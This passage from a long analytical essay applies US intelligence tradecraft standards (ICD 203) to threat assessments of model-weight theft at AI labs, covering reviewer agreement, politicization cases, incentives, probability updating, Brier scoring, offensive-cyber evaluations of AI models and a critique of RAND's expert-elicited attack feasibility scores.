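Each agency must evaluate its own products against ICD 203 and report to ODNI every year. ODNI also reviews analysis from all the agencies, focusing on certain regions or subjects each year. Its staff evaluate hundreds of products, survey analysts and interview senior readers, according to ODNI's archived web page *Objectivity*. Two evaluators grade each product separately and then discuss their grades, and a third checks the result (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, 2018).

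Allied countries review analysis differently. CENTRA Technology reports that in Britain, boards of senior analysts from several organisations give feedback on products. In Australia, analysts must defend their key judgments from the previous year to a senior manager. The Australian reviews take time away from new work, and analysts may start to think that only the key judgments matter.

If a manager changes a conclusion to please a reader, the analyst can go to an ombuds. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first, but they can go straight to ODNI's ombuds if they doubt those procedures would keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds can advise, arbitrate or open an inquiry.

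Zulauf (2021), in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, recalls a case from his time as ODNI's ombuds. In late 2020, analysts complained about the handling of analysis on Russian and Chinese threats to US elections. Almost all of them had asked their managers for help without success, and the ombuds of three agencies then came to Zulauf. He told John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, that Ratcliffe and other leaders had violated the law and intelligence directives. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket, but Ratcliffe let Zulauf's report go out unchanged.

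The complaint route worked, but the report is dated 6 January 2021, two months after the election. The route also depended on an official who was prepared to lose his job. Zulauf writes that surveys and evaluations show that politicization is rare. However, analysts may not answer a survey frankly if they fear their managers.

### How far graders agree

If two reviewers give the same report very different grades, an author learns little from either. Marcoci and colleagues tested how closely reviewers agree by having postgraduate students grade reports on invented intelligence problems. The students used a simplified version of ODNI's rating scale, which covered eight of the nine tradecraft standards and left out the one on changes since earlier assessments.

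The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, below 0.40 is poor and above 0.60 is good. Groups of three untrained graders scored 0.29. In a second experiment, the graders first spent 45 minutes practising on a sample report, and groups of three scored 0.61. Both figures have margins of error wide enough to include no agreement. The people who graded each report in the second experiment had also practised together, which may have inflated their agreement.

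*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) describes a more precise test. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays trained for two hours, then each graded the same 64 reports. The table shows, for each group size, how closely the average grades from two groups of that size would match.

| Number of graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
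| 15 | 0.90 |

The researchers recommend at least three graders. Three graders who ignored the standard on visual material agreed almost as well as six who included it (0.76 against 0.77), so a lab can save effort by not grading visual material. Neither study used professional evaluators or real intelligence reports. Professionals have more practice, but real reports are harder to judge.

The graders in the 2019 study also complained of box-ticking. One felt authors gained marks just for adding headings and separating information. Another saw reports score highly for a clear message that didn't answer the question. A report that gave a probability without explaining it could get a "fair", while one that gave an incorrect explanation lost marks. An author at a lab who wanted a good grade might therefore learn to show less reasoning.

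Neither study tested whether reports with better grades reach correct conclusions more often. The scale has a criterion called "makes accurate judgments", but graders use it to score how clear and definite a report's judgments are, since they can't know what will happen. There is some evidence that the grades reflect good reasoning, though good reasoning from bad information can still lead to a wrong conclusion. In the 2018 experiments, trained graders' scores correlated at 0.61 with ratings by more experienced assessors, compared with 0.29 for untrained graders.

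Thomas Fingar, who led ODNI's early reforms of analysis, said data on thousands of products showed that "we're getting better". That could mean that judgments became more accurate, or only that analysts complied better with the standards. Marcoci and colleagues quote Tetlock and Mellers, who call the assumption that compliance brings accuracy "a massive institutional bet".

A lab would probably have to write its own grading guide, because ODNI's rating scale does not appear to be public, according to van Gelder (2019). Van Gelder also questions the scale's reliability and validity. Reviewers could use the lab's guide to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, not just whether the report has a section on evidence.

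### The dispute over Russia and the 2016 election

Graders who read only the finished text may also miss what happened during the writing. Partly for this reason, the US agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election has been disputed for years. The classified version is dated 30 December 2016, and a public version followed in January 2017.

The assessment attributed three aims to Russia: undermining public faith in American democracy, damaging Hillary Clinton, and helping Donald Trump win. At the meeting to agree on the draft, everyone accepted high confidence for the first two. The CIA and FBI also stated high confidence in the third, that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Trump, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, stated only moderate confidence. The NSA and a few others were uneasy because the sources were limited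 and there might be another explanation.

In May 2025 Ratcliffe, by then the CIA's director, ordered his agency's analysts to review how the assessment was made. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) sided with the NSA on the disputed judgment. The assessment's annex said that high confidence generally meant high-quality information from multiple sources, but this judgment relied mainly on one secret report. The assessment also left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won, and it explored no alternatives.

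The reviewers traced many of these faults to the process. The main authors had less than a week to write the draft, and other agencies had less than two days to discuss it. Most participants first saw the secret report at the only meeting. One working day before that meeting, John Brennan, then the CIA's director, told staff that agency heads already had a "strong consensus" on Russia's intent. The officers who wrote the draft consistently said they had felt no pressure to reach particular conclusions, but the reviewers thought Brennan's message could have discouraged debate.

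The FBI's leaders also insisted on including the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump and Russia. Senior CIA managers objected strongly. The agency heads put a summary of the dossier in an annex, with a note that the analysts had not used it to reach their conclusions. But the main text listed the annex among its support for the "aspired" judgment.

Despite all this, the reviewers found much of the tradecraft robust and called the overall assessment defensible. They checked the raw intelligence behind the secret report and found that the authors' interpretation fit it best. They concluded that one judgment deserved less confidence, but not that it was false.

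Public accounts of the review differed much more than its findings justified. According to The Japan Times, Ratcliffe posted that officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals" but did not mention that the review backed the earlier conclusion. He had some grounds for complaint, since Brennan had overruled experienced managers and the process had excluded two agencies that would normally have taken part. Three weeks later Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, released other documents and accused the Obama administration of a "treasonous conspiracy", which the review had not found.

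Defenders of the assessment also simplified the review. In the newspaper article *Tulsi Gabbard abandoned intelligence standards with Obama ‘treason’ allegation*, O'Neill (2025), a retired CIA executive, quotes the review as finding that the assessment "was robust", but the reviewers said this only of "much of" its tradecraft. House Intelligence Committee Democrats cited the review as confirmation that the dossier had played no role in the conclusions. That is consistent with the note in the annex, but the reviewers still thought that referring to the dossier had made weak claims look like credible support. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accused Ratcliffe of encouraging people to rewrite history.

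The review has its own conflicts of interest. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that Ratcliffe had aggressively challenged the Russia investigation as a member of Congress, and the president he served called Russian interference a hoax. The reviewers were CIA analysts judging work that their own directorate had led. Their most credible findings are therefore that the assessment was defensible, which went against Ratcliffe's interests, and that the CIA had overstated its confidence, which went against the directorate's.

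The NSA's recorded dissent was the one safeguard that clearly worked. Readers in 2017 could see that the agencies disagreed about the strength of the evidence, eight years before the CIA formally reviewed it. CIA officers involved at the time said an earlier review would have been too politically sensitive.

### Pressure while the rules stand

Since 2025, critics have argued that political pressure is weakening the standards even without changes to their text. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, by a former CIA manager, describes a February 2025 assessment of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The National Intelligence Council judged it unlikely that Venezuela's government was directing the gang in the United States. The White House wanted to show such a link so that it could use an old wartime law against alleged gang members.

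Gabbard's chief of staff told the council's leaders to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it against her or the president. The April version softened the language but kept the judgment. After its release in May, Gabbard fired the council's acting chair and his deputy. A reviewer who graded only the April text might have found nothing wrong with it, but other analysts would have noticed the firings.

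Gabbard's office said it had removed the two officials for "politicizing intelligence", and both she and Ratcliffe presented their changes as correcting earlier bias. Political bias can also come from subordinates, and Zulauf's definition of politicization includes analysts who alter their own work to oppose a policy. But the emails about the Venezuela assessment are specific evidence of pressure from above, and Gabbard's office offered no comparable public evidence that the two officials had distorted the assessment.

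Concern about the politicization of intelligence has continued into 2026. In June, O'Neill (2026) argued in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* that appointing Bill Pulte as acting director suggested a more political role for ODNI. In July, Curlee (2026) wrote in *What They Want to Hear* that analysts were learning to stay silent from firings and withdrawn security clearances. The same month, Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) discussed a survey in which CIA analysts worried about political influence on their objectivity. A survey of analysts' worries can't establish how many assessments have changed. A lab that receives a government warning should therefore look at the evidence behind it, even if the warning follows ICD 203 in form.

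### Who gains from the answer at an AI lab

People who assess threats to an AI lab may have commercial or political interests in the result, and these interests pull in different directions.

| Who makes or influences the assessment | Answer that would help them | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's security team | The threat is high | It could get more staff and money |
| The lab's product managers | The threat is low | An isolated facility might delay their work |
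| The lab's policy staff | Foreign states are a serious threat | The lab may want government help or limits on foreign rivals |
| A security vendor | The threat is high and its product stops it | It sells the remedy |
| A government agency | Whatever supports its policy | It may be defending an export rule or a budget |

A board should be more cautious about a conclusion when everyone who supports it also gains from it. The conclusion may still be right. The security team, for example, may want a bigger budget because it has found a real weakness.

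The lab as a whole can be tempted to persuade officials that a foreign service is close to stealing its model while persuading customers that the model is safe. A board member can check for this by asking whether the lab gives both audiences the same probability of theft.

A vendor can also influence the assessment by choosing what to examine. A company that sells login protection will tend to look for stolen passwords rather than a poorly guarded copy of the lab's model at the cloud supplier. Before hiring the company, the lab could ask what finding would lead it to advise against buying its own product.

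### Safeguards a lab can copy

CENTRA Technology describes a version of ICD 203 for banks in which analysts replaced the rule on political considerations with one on business pressures. A lab should make the same change. But the bank analysts also added a rule that analysis should appear only if it helps the bottom line, and a manager could use that rule to remove an unwelcome finding.

Disney's threat analysis team, which had six members in 2020, has colleagues review every analysis and challenge its assumptions. It also checks how openly outside vendors explain their methods. A lab could do the same with a small team, but reviewers who report to the same manager as the author may share that manager's interests.

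For the invented case, the lab could choose three reviewers who had no part in the draft, with at least one from outside the company. They should practise on an old assessment, then grade the new one separately before discussing it. If they grade its description of sources "excellent", "good" and "poor", the lab should ask the reviewer who chose "poor" why before averaging the grades. That reviewer may be the only one who noticed the missing logs from the cloud supplier.

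Reviewers should also give their own probabilities. The author has to know what estimate would change the board's decision, which makes it tempting to move a number slightly past that point. Reviewers don't need to know this, so they can write down their estimates before seeing the author's figure or the price of the facility.

If a disagreement remains, the assessment should record it next to the main judgment, as in "The infrastructure team puts the chance of theft at 25%, not 10%, because it doubts that the inventory of copies is complete." Averaging two estimates of 10% and one of 25% gives 15%, but that figure omits the reason for the disagreement, so the board should see both the average and the dissent.

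The lab should also keep the author's original draft and record who later changed any important judgment and why. Just Security proposes that Congress require something similar when political appointees alter an intelligence assessment. The board could then see whether an executive had changed "unlikely" to "very unlikely" the night before the vote.

An author who comes under pressure needs someone outside the security and product teams to report it to, such as a named board member with the right to read every draft. A lab will find it harder to promise confidentiality than an agency with thousands of staff. If only two people worked on the assessment, everyone will guess who complained, so the lab also needs a rule against punishing whoever complains.

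A lab has no equivalent of the NSA, a separate organisation with its own evidence and head that could refuse to express high confidence in a judgement. All the lab's employees ultimately answer to the same chief executive. The law doesn't give its analysts an ombuds, and nobody sends a legislature a list of their complaints.

Outside reviewers can fill part of this gap if their contract guarantees them access to the evidence, the same pay whatever they conclude, and the right to send a dissent directly to the board. But the lab still chooses them, so the board should ask whether the lab has ever rehired a reviewer who disagreed with it.

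## Keeping the estimate current and scoring it

Even an estimate that passes careful review goes out of date. The board may vote weeks after the author finishes the draft, and the forecast covers a year in which the service, its tools and the lab's defences can change.

### Dates, indicators and reasons for a change

ICD 203 doesn't specify which dates an assessment should carry. A lab's assessment needs at least three: the date new information was last added, the period the estimate covers, and the date of its next review.

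The period matters because the time left in it keeps shrinking. Suppose the author puts the chance of theft during 2027 at 10%, spread evenly over the year, and nobody has discovered a theft by 1 July. The chance of a theft in the remaining six months is then only about 5%. An author who still writes "10% by the end of the year" about future thefts has roughly doubled the monthly risk, perhaps without noticing. But if one theft in five is discovered, the chance that the service steals the weights at any time in 2027 is still about 9%, because an undiscovered theft may already have happened. The author has to tell the board which of the two figures it is reading.

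Three of the nine tradecraft standards call for indicators. A lab can make indicators more useful by deciding in advance how much each one would change the estimate. The middle column of the next table gives invented figures for how many times as likely each observation is in a year with a theft as in a year without one.

| Observation | Times as likely | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A government agency warns that the service has targeted the lab | 4 | 31% |
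| An unknown recruiter contacts an employee who can read the weights | 1.2 | 12% |
| Reliable reporting shows that the service has turned to distillation | 0.4 | 4% |

Recruiters contact AI researchers constantly, so one more approach means little. Writing the figures down beforehand also makes it harder for an author to explain away an unwelcome sign.

Standard 7 requires an explanation when a judgment changes. It can be short, but ODNI wants it to name the new information or different reasoning behind the judgment, without "boilerplate language". "The threat continues to evolve" would not meet this standard. The lab's author could write: "We have raised our estimate from 10% to 31% because a government agency told us on 26 February that the service has targeted us. Our view of our own defences has not changed."

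A change in reasoning needs the same care. If the author discovers that three reports all came from one vendor and cuts the estimate from 20% to 12%, the board may think the service has become less of a threat, when only the author's assessment of the evidence has changed.

Forecasters who revise their estimates more often seem to be more accurate. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. How often people updated their beliefs was one of the main predictors of accuracy, along with political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. This doesn't prove that updating improves accuracy, since careful people may update more often.

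### How quickly evidence about attackers expires

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which 157 people received hacking challenges. Half could use AI models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and its challenges included three attacks that went from first entry to final goal.

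AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, it raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technically trained participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse to answer at least once.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, which can run commands and correct their own mistakes. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and the researchers mainly stepped in when a process froze.

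The two results are compatible because the first study measured how much chatbots helped people, while the second measured what agents could do almost alone. RAND did not repeat the trial with novices, so nobody knows what share of them would succeed with an agent. One agent also built on a different model's earlier progress on a target, and no defenders were trying to stop the attacks.

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, but the retest describes AI capabilities as of April. A lab that read the trial on publication day and concluded that AI gave novices little help would have been relying on evidence that newer tools had already made out of date. The estimate should therefore record which AI models a study tested, and when.

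Models have since passed harder tests too. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built tougher simulations, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the simulated network belongs to a company that produces sensitive commercial research, which makes it a fairly close match for an AI lab.

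AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer might not get the same results. That protection may not last, because people can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's controls. AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap holds, anyone could have a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027, halfway through the lab's forecast period.

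Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on the day AISI published. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Because fromIT sells security services, it gains if customers order a new analysis, but the test results support the advice.

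None of this shows that a leading intelligence service has become much more skilled, since it already employs experts. The change is probably greatest for attackers in the OC1 and OC2 classes. But AI agents could let a state run more operations with the same staff. If 20 independent operations give a 10% chance of theft in a year, 40 give a 19% chance, even if each operation is no better than before.

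### Scoring five judgments

An author who updates estimates often still needs to check how accurate they are. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, can measure this for a single author too. In January 2029, the lab scores five judgments its author made before the vote. The forecasts and outcomes are invented.

| Judgment | Forecast | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
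| The cloud supplier will hand over its access logs before the vote | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A hired test team will reach the weights within six weeks | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| A storage search will find a copy that is not in the inventory | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| The vendor will publish another report on the service by May 2027 | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| By the end of 2028, someone will find evidence that the service copied the weights in 2027 | 2% | No | 0.0004 |
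| **Average** | | | **0.156** |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the author did better than that. More than four fifths of the total error comes from the vendor's report, which the board cares about least, and almost none comes from the judgment it cares about most. If investigators had found evidence of a theft, that judgment would have scored 0.96 and the average would have risen to 0.35, worse than answering 50% throughout. A lab should therefore look at the separate scores as well as the average.

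Squaring the difference rewards honesty. Suppose the author believes the test team has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% gives a worse score of 0.30. With the plain difference, reporting 70% would give an expected error of 0.42 and reporting 100% would give only 0.30, so the author would do better by claiming to be certain.

Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts. For example, about 70% of the events to which an author gives a 70% probability should happen. Five judgments are too few to test this, and even ten forecasts of 70% are little evidence, because a perfectly calibrated author would see anywhere from five to nine of the ten events happen about 92% of the time.

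As well as good calibration, an analyst needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If one security alert in ten is serious, an analyst who gives every alert a 10% chance of being serious is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the lab which alerts to investigate.

### The record of real forecasts

The best results come from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%.

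The score has three parts, and each explains something about the analysts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first number is the score someone would get by giving every event the overall base rate. Discrimination lowered the score by 0.182, and imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016. The calibration error was mostly underconfidence, with probabilities on average about 8 points too close to 50%. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

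Barnes had promoted the use of numbers in this unit, so the study partly assesses a co-author's own reform. But two outside experts judged the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked. The researchers left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. Including them with partial marks raised the Brier score only to 0.090. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found very good calibration and some underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts expressed in words. It found no evidence that the analysts did well because their topics were easy.

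There is less evidence on American estimates. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) covers 237 forecasts from 14 documents. Only two of the documents were US National Intelligence Estimates, one on Iraq and one on terrorism. The other 12 came from the private companies Stratfor and Jane's. Because the documents rarely gave numbers, experienced readers wrote down the probability that each forecast seemed to imply. Other people, who had not seen the forecasts, then judged whether the events had happened. They could determine the outcome for 187 of the forecasts.

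Calibration was good. For example, 80% of the events that readers put at about 90% took place. But the average forecast was 36 percentage points from the outcome, compared with 50 for answering 50% every time. Lehner and colleagues attribute this error to the choice of topics. Short documents leave out obvious predictions and cover hard questions, usually describing what the writers think is likely. Most of the implied probabilities were between 70% and 90%, and even perfectly calibrated forecasts in that range produce large errors. The average error was 49 points for the national estimate on Iraq and 29 for the one on terrorism.

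Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used the same approach on 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports, and the forecasts did badly. Events that readers judged about 70% likely happened 33% of the time, and those they judged about 50% likely happened 9% of the time. The typical gap between the readers' estimates and the actual frequencies was about 31 percentage points, compared with 13 in both the Canadian study and the 2012 one.

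National security officials also did badly when they answered from intuition. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman's 2025 study, collected more than 60,000 probability estimates from 1,894 officials. Most of the estimates were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements the officials thought 90% likely were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to everything.

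A randomly chosen group of officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a chart showing by how much. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. That is a useful gain for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than 0.25, and they took the survey immediately afterward, so the effect may fade.

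### Why the studies disagree

The Canadian analysts were too cautious and Friedman's officials far too bold, partly because their tasks differed. The officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions quickly. The Canadians wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability to several sceptical audiences made the analysts careful. Analysts can also choose what to forecast, while people taking a survey can't avoid questions they know nothing about.

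The gap between the Canadian and American reports is harder to explain, since both came from professionals whose work was reviewed. Stastny and Lehner thought their questions were unusually difficult. The study's method may also explain some of the gap, because the Canadians supplied their own probabilities, while readers guessed the probabilities for the American reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the guesses differed by at least 50 percentage points. A published reply, *Too soon to tell*, points out that the guesses correlated strongly with the readers' own opinions, so the study may have partly scored the readers. The reports' vague wording is a real problem, but it is separate from poor forecasting.

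A lab can't safely apply a correction from any of these studies to its own estimates. Mandel and Barnes tried to correct the Canadians' underconfidence by moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the unit's scale, which turned 10% into 0%. Friedman advises officials who think something is unlikely to treat the chance as closer to 40% than to 10%. Applied to the lab's 10% estimate of theft, the first correction would lead the board to disregard the service, and the second would probably lead it to buy the isolated facility. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy the adjustment before studying their own forecasts.

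### Why cyber warnings are hard to score

These studies deal mainly with politics and war, so they provide little evidence of how well anyone forecasts hacking. Lehner and colleagues' method could be applied to public cyber warnings, including those in the Annual Threat Assessment that US intelligence agencies give to Congress, but only if the warning describes something people could later recognise.

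Some recent British warnings are easier to score than others. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers. That judgment uses a standard probability term but gives no date or measure, so almost any increase would confirm it. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) gives its projections an end date of 2028. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Readers can check that warning in November 2028 if they first agree on how much an attack must use AI to count as "AI-powered".

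Even with clearer wording, estimates would be hard to score because the most important events are rare. Suppose one author puts the yearly chance of theft at 10% and another puts it at 2%, and they watch ten similar labs for a year. If they would learn of every theft, the chance of seeing none is 35% if the first author is right and 82% if the second is. A year with no known thefts therefore favours the second author's estimate by a factor of only 2.3. If only one theft in five is discovered, the chances are 82% and 96%, and the factor falls to 1.2, so the disagreement could last for decades.

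Defenders also react to warnings. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The warning may have been exaggerated, the fixes may have worked, attacks may have risen without anyone noticing, or three months may have been too soon to tell.

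The lab's author faces this problem on a smaller scale. If the board builds the isolated facility because of the estimate, nobody will find out what would have happened without the facility. Judgments about capability are also hard to score, because a service that could steal the weights but never tries leaves the same record as one that couldn't.

### Forecasts a lab can score

The author can still make forecasts about related events whose outcomes the lab will learn. The probabilities here are invented.

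| Forecast | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A hired team will reach the stored weights within six weeks (70%) | The author's view of the lab's defences | The service may have more skill and more time |
| Security staff will notice a dummy file leaving the network within 24 hours (40%) | The chance of discovering a theft | A thief might send the file in small pieces |
| A named public database will list three to eight thefts from AI companies in 2027 (80%) | The author's view of attackers' general activity | Thefts that companies hide or never discover |
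| AISI will report by the end of 2027 that an open-weight model has solved Zero Energy (60%) | The author's view of how fast hacking tools spread | Whether the service uses such tools against the lab |

The database forecast depends on what companies disclose. A new reporting law could double the count even if the number of thefts stayed the same, so the author should name the database and the counting rules before the year starts. The author also needs a rule for scoring the AISI forecast if AISI never runs the test.

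Someone other than the author should judge whether each forecast event happened, preferably without seeing the probabilities. This matters even for events that seem clear. In the 2012 study, pairs of raters who both gave a definite answer agreed only 79% of the time.

The dummy-file test is easy enough to repeat every month, using a different route and time of day, and would give the lab twelve results a year. Asking five people to forecast each test would show who forecasts best, but the lab would still have only twelve events to score, and one badly configured alarm could distort all five scores.

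Forecasting drills accurately gives only limited support to an estimate of what a hostile state will do, because the state chooses its own methods and timing. The board can learn more when the forecasts are wrong. If test teams succeed in most of the drills where the author gave them a 20% chance, the author misunderstands the lab's own defences, and the board has good reason to doubt the 10% estimate of theft, which depends on those defences.

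## Checking published threat assessments of AI labs against the standards

Someone assessing threats to an AI lab can test the lab's own defences but has to rely mostly on other people's work to learn about attackers. RAND, US government agencies, think tanks and AI companies have all published judgments about who could take what from an AI lab. Before using one, the assessor should check exactly what the writers judged, what evidence they had, how they stated likelihood and confidence, and which other explanations they considered.

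Most of these writers never agreed to follow ICD 203, so they break no rule when their work doesn't meet it. The NSA and the FBI's intelligence staff belong to the US intelligence community, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and civilian agencies protect their networks, does not.

Unlike an estimate, an advisory is meant to tell defenders what attackers are doing and how to stop them, and the agencies may leave out evidence that would expose a source. But readers often use an advisory as an estimate, and the standards then help them judge how much they can conclude from each claim.

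### How RAND produced its scores

In 2024 RAND published scores from 1 to 5 for how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each of five classes of attacker. Experts first gave their own estimates. The researchers then showed experts a tentative set of scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could debate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls the result a "conceptual average", meaning the researchers' own rounded judgment of where opinion centred.

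This used busy people's time sensibly, but it probably affected the scores, because people who see a tentative number tend to stay close to it. The researchers also encouraged experts to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so a score might have gone unchallenged because everyone agreed with it or because nobody got round to checking it.

The researchers also disregarded any opinion that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't use a method its members had already used. They were right to do so, but this rule could raise scores and would rarely lower them, because a known case can show that attackers have a capability but can hardly ever show that they lack one.

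An average of 3 might come from experts who all said 3, or from a group split between 1 and 5. RAND describes in words where the experts disagreed. Their views were fairly close on ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords, but far apart on physical break-ins, supply chain attacks and the recruitment of insiders. For attacks specific to AI, most agreed that the answer was unknown. An author who relies on these scores to expect an OC4 operation to bribe an employee should say that the experts disagreed about both the method and the attacker.

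RAND gives several reasons why its assessment may be too low. Security experts don't know every attack method, new ones will appear, and most advanced operations never become public. A state can also reuse a hacking tool it already owns for much less than the tool cost to develop. These are good reasons, but a reviewer applying ICD 203 would also ask why the assessment may be too high. For example, each score describes the most capable attacker in a class, so it overstates what a typical member could do.

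The supporting figures on state attackers vary in quality. RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and writes that the FBI's director "implied" that China has more than 175,000 hackers. "Implied" gives a careful reader some warning, but a source descriptor would also include the fact that the director ran an agency that competes for money to fight those hackers.

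None of this matters much for choosing defences. When the researchers assigned security measures to levels, they treated any score above 1 as feasible, so a 2 and a 5 both called for protection. The precise score matters far more to someone who wants to turn it into a probability.

### Why a score can measure agreement

For their study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 methods, 38 of them from the earlier report. The six new ones include drawing secrets out of former employees and reading over someone's shoulder. Twenty experts took part, half at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half on their own time.

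The researchers asked the experts whether each method was feasible, yes or no, then combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A later chapter instead describes the experts as rating each method from 1 to 5. Readers need to know which account is right, because a scale made from yes-or-no answers measures something different from direct ratings.

A hypothetical panel shows why. Suppose each of 20 experts answers "yes" if they privately think an attack has at least a 50% chance of success. The simplest conversion is

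score = 1 + 4 × (share of experts who answer yes).

| Experts' private estimates | Average probability | Yes answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 think 95% | 95% | 20 | 5 |
| All 20 think 55% | 55% | 20 | 5 |
| All 20 think 45% | 45% | 0 | 1 |
| 10 think 95%, 10 think 5% | 50% | 10 | 3 |
| 12 think 55%, 8 think 5% | 35% | 12 | 3.4 |

The score shows how many experts put an attack's chance of success above a threshold, and they may not all use the same threshold. The first two attacks get the same score although one is much more likely to succeed. The last attack gets 3.4 and the third gets 1, although the experts on average give the last a lower chance of success.

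This helps explain one of the study's more surprising results, that the experts rated human intelligence methods, such as bribery and extortion, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. An amateur with $1,000 is worse at recruiting a researcher than a state intelligence service is, but the scores can't show the difference if nearly all the experts answer "yes" for both.

The choice of experts can also change a score, even when nothing about the attacker changes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted whether advanced physical protection was necessary or worth its cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought it essential. If a question split a panel completely along these lines, the score would be 4 with 15 intelligence specialists and 5 cybersecurity specialists, but 2 with the numbers reversed.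 The actual panel included three specialists in human intelligence attacks, but only one in supply chain attacks and one in AI research.

Experts can answer hundreds of yes-or-no questions without pretending to know whether a chance is 60% or 70%, and a lab choosing defences mainly needs to know which attacks to take seriously. If experts make independent errors and share a threshold, more "yes" answers should usually mean a higher probability. But converting a 4 into "80%" requires knowing the threshold.

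The author also cannot look up most of the scores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full results, but that appendix is about dividing secrets among separate teams and contains no scores. Their summary page on RAND's website, dated 20 July 2026, mentions no separate file. With 44 methods and five classes, there should be 220 scores, but readers have only a description of the main patterns.

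Some of those patterns are useful even without numbers. The experts thought attackers of every class could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, mainly because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes. A lab can fix such mistakes without knowing how likely each attack is. But the ratings of weaker attackers may be out of date, because the workshop took place almost a year before RAND found that AI agents could solve hacking challenges with little human help.

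### What "can likely thwart" means

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce RAND's definition of security level 4, at which a system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". They don't give a percentage for "likely" or a number of operations for "most".

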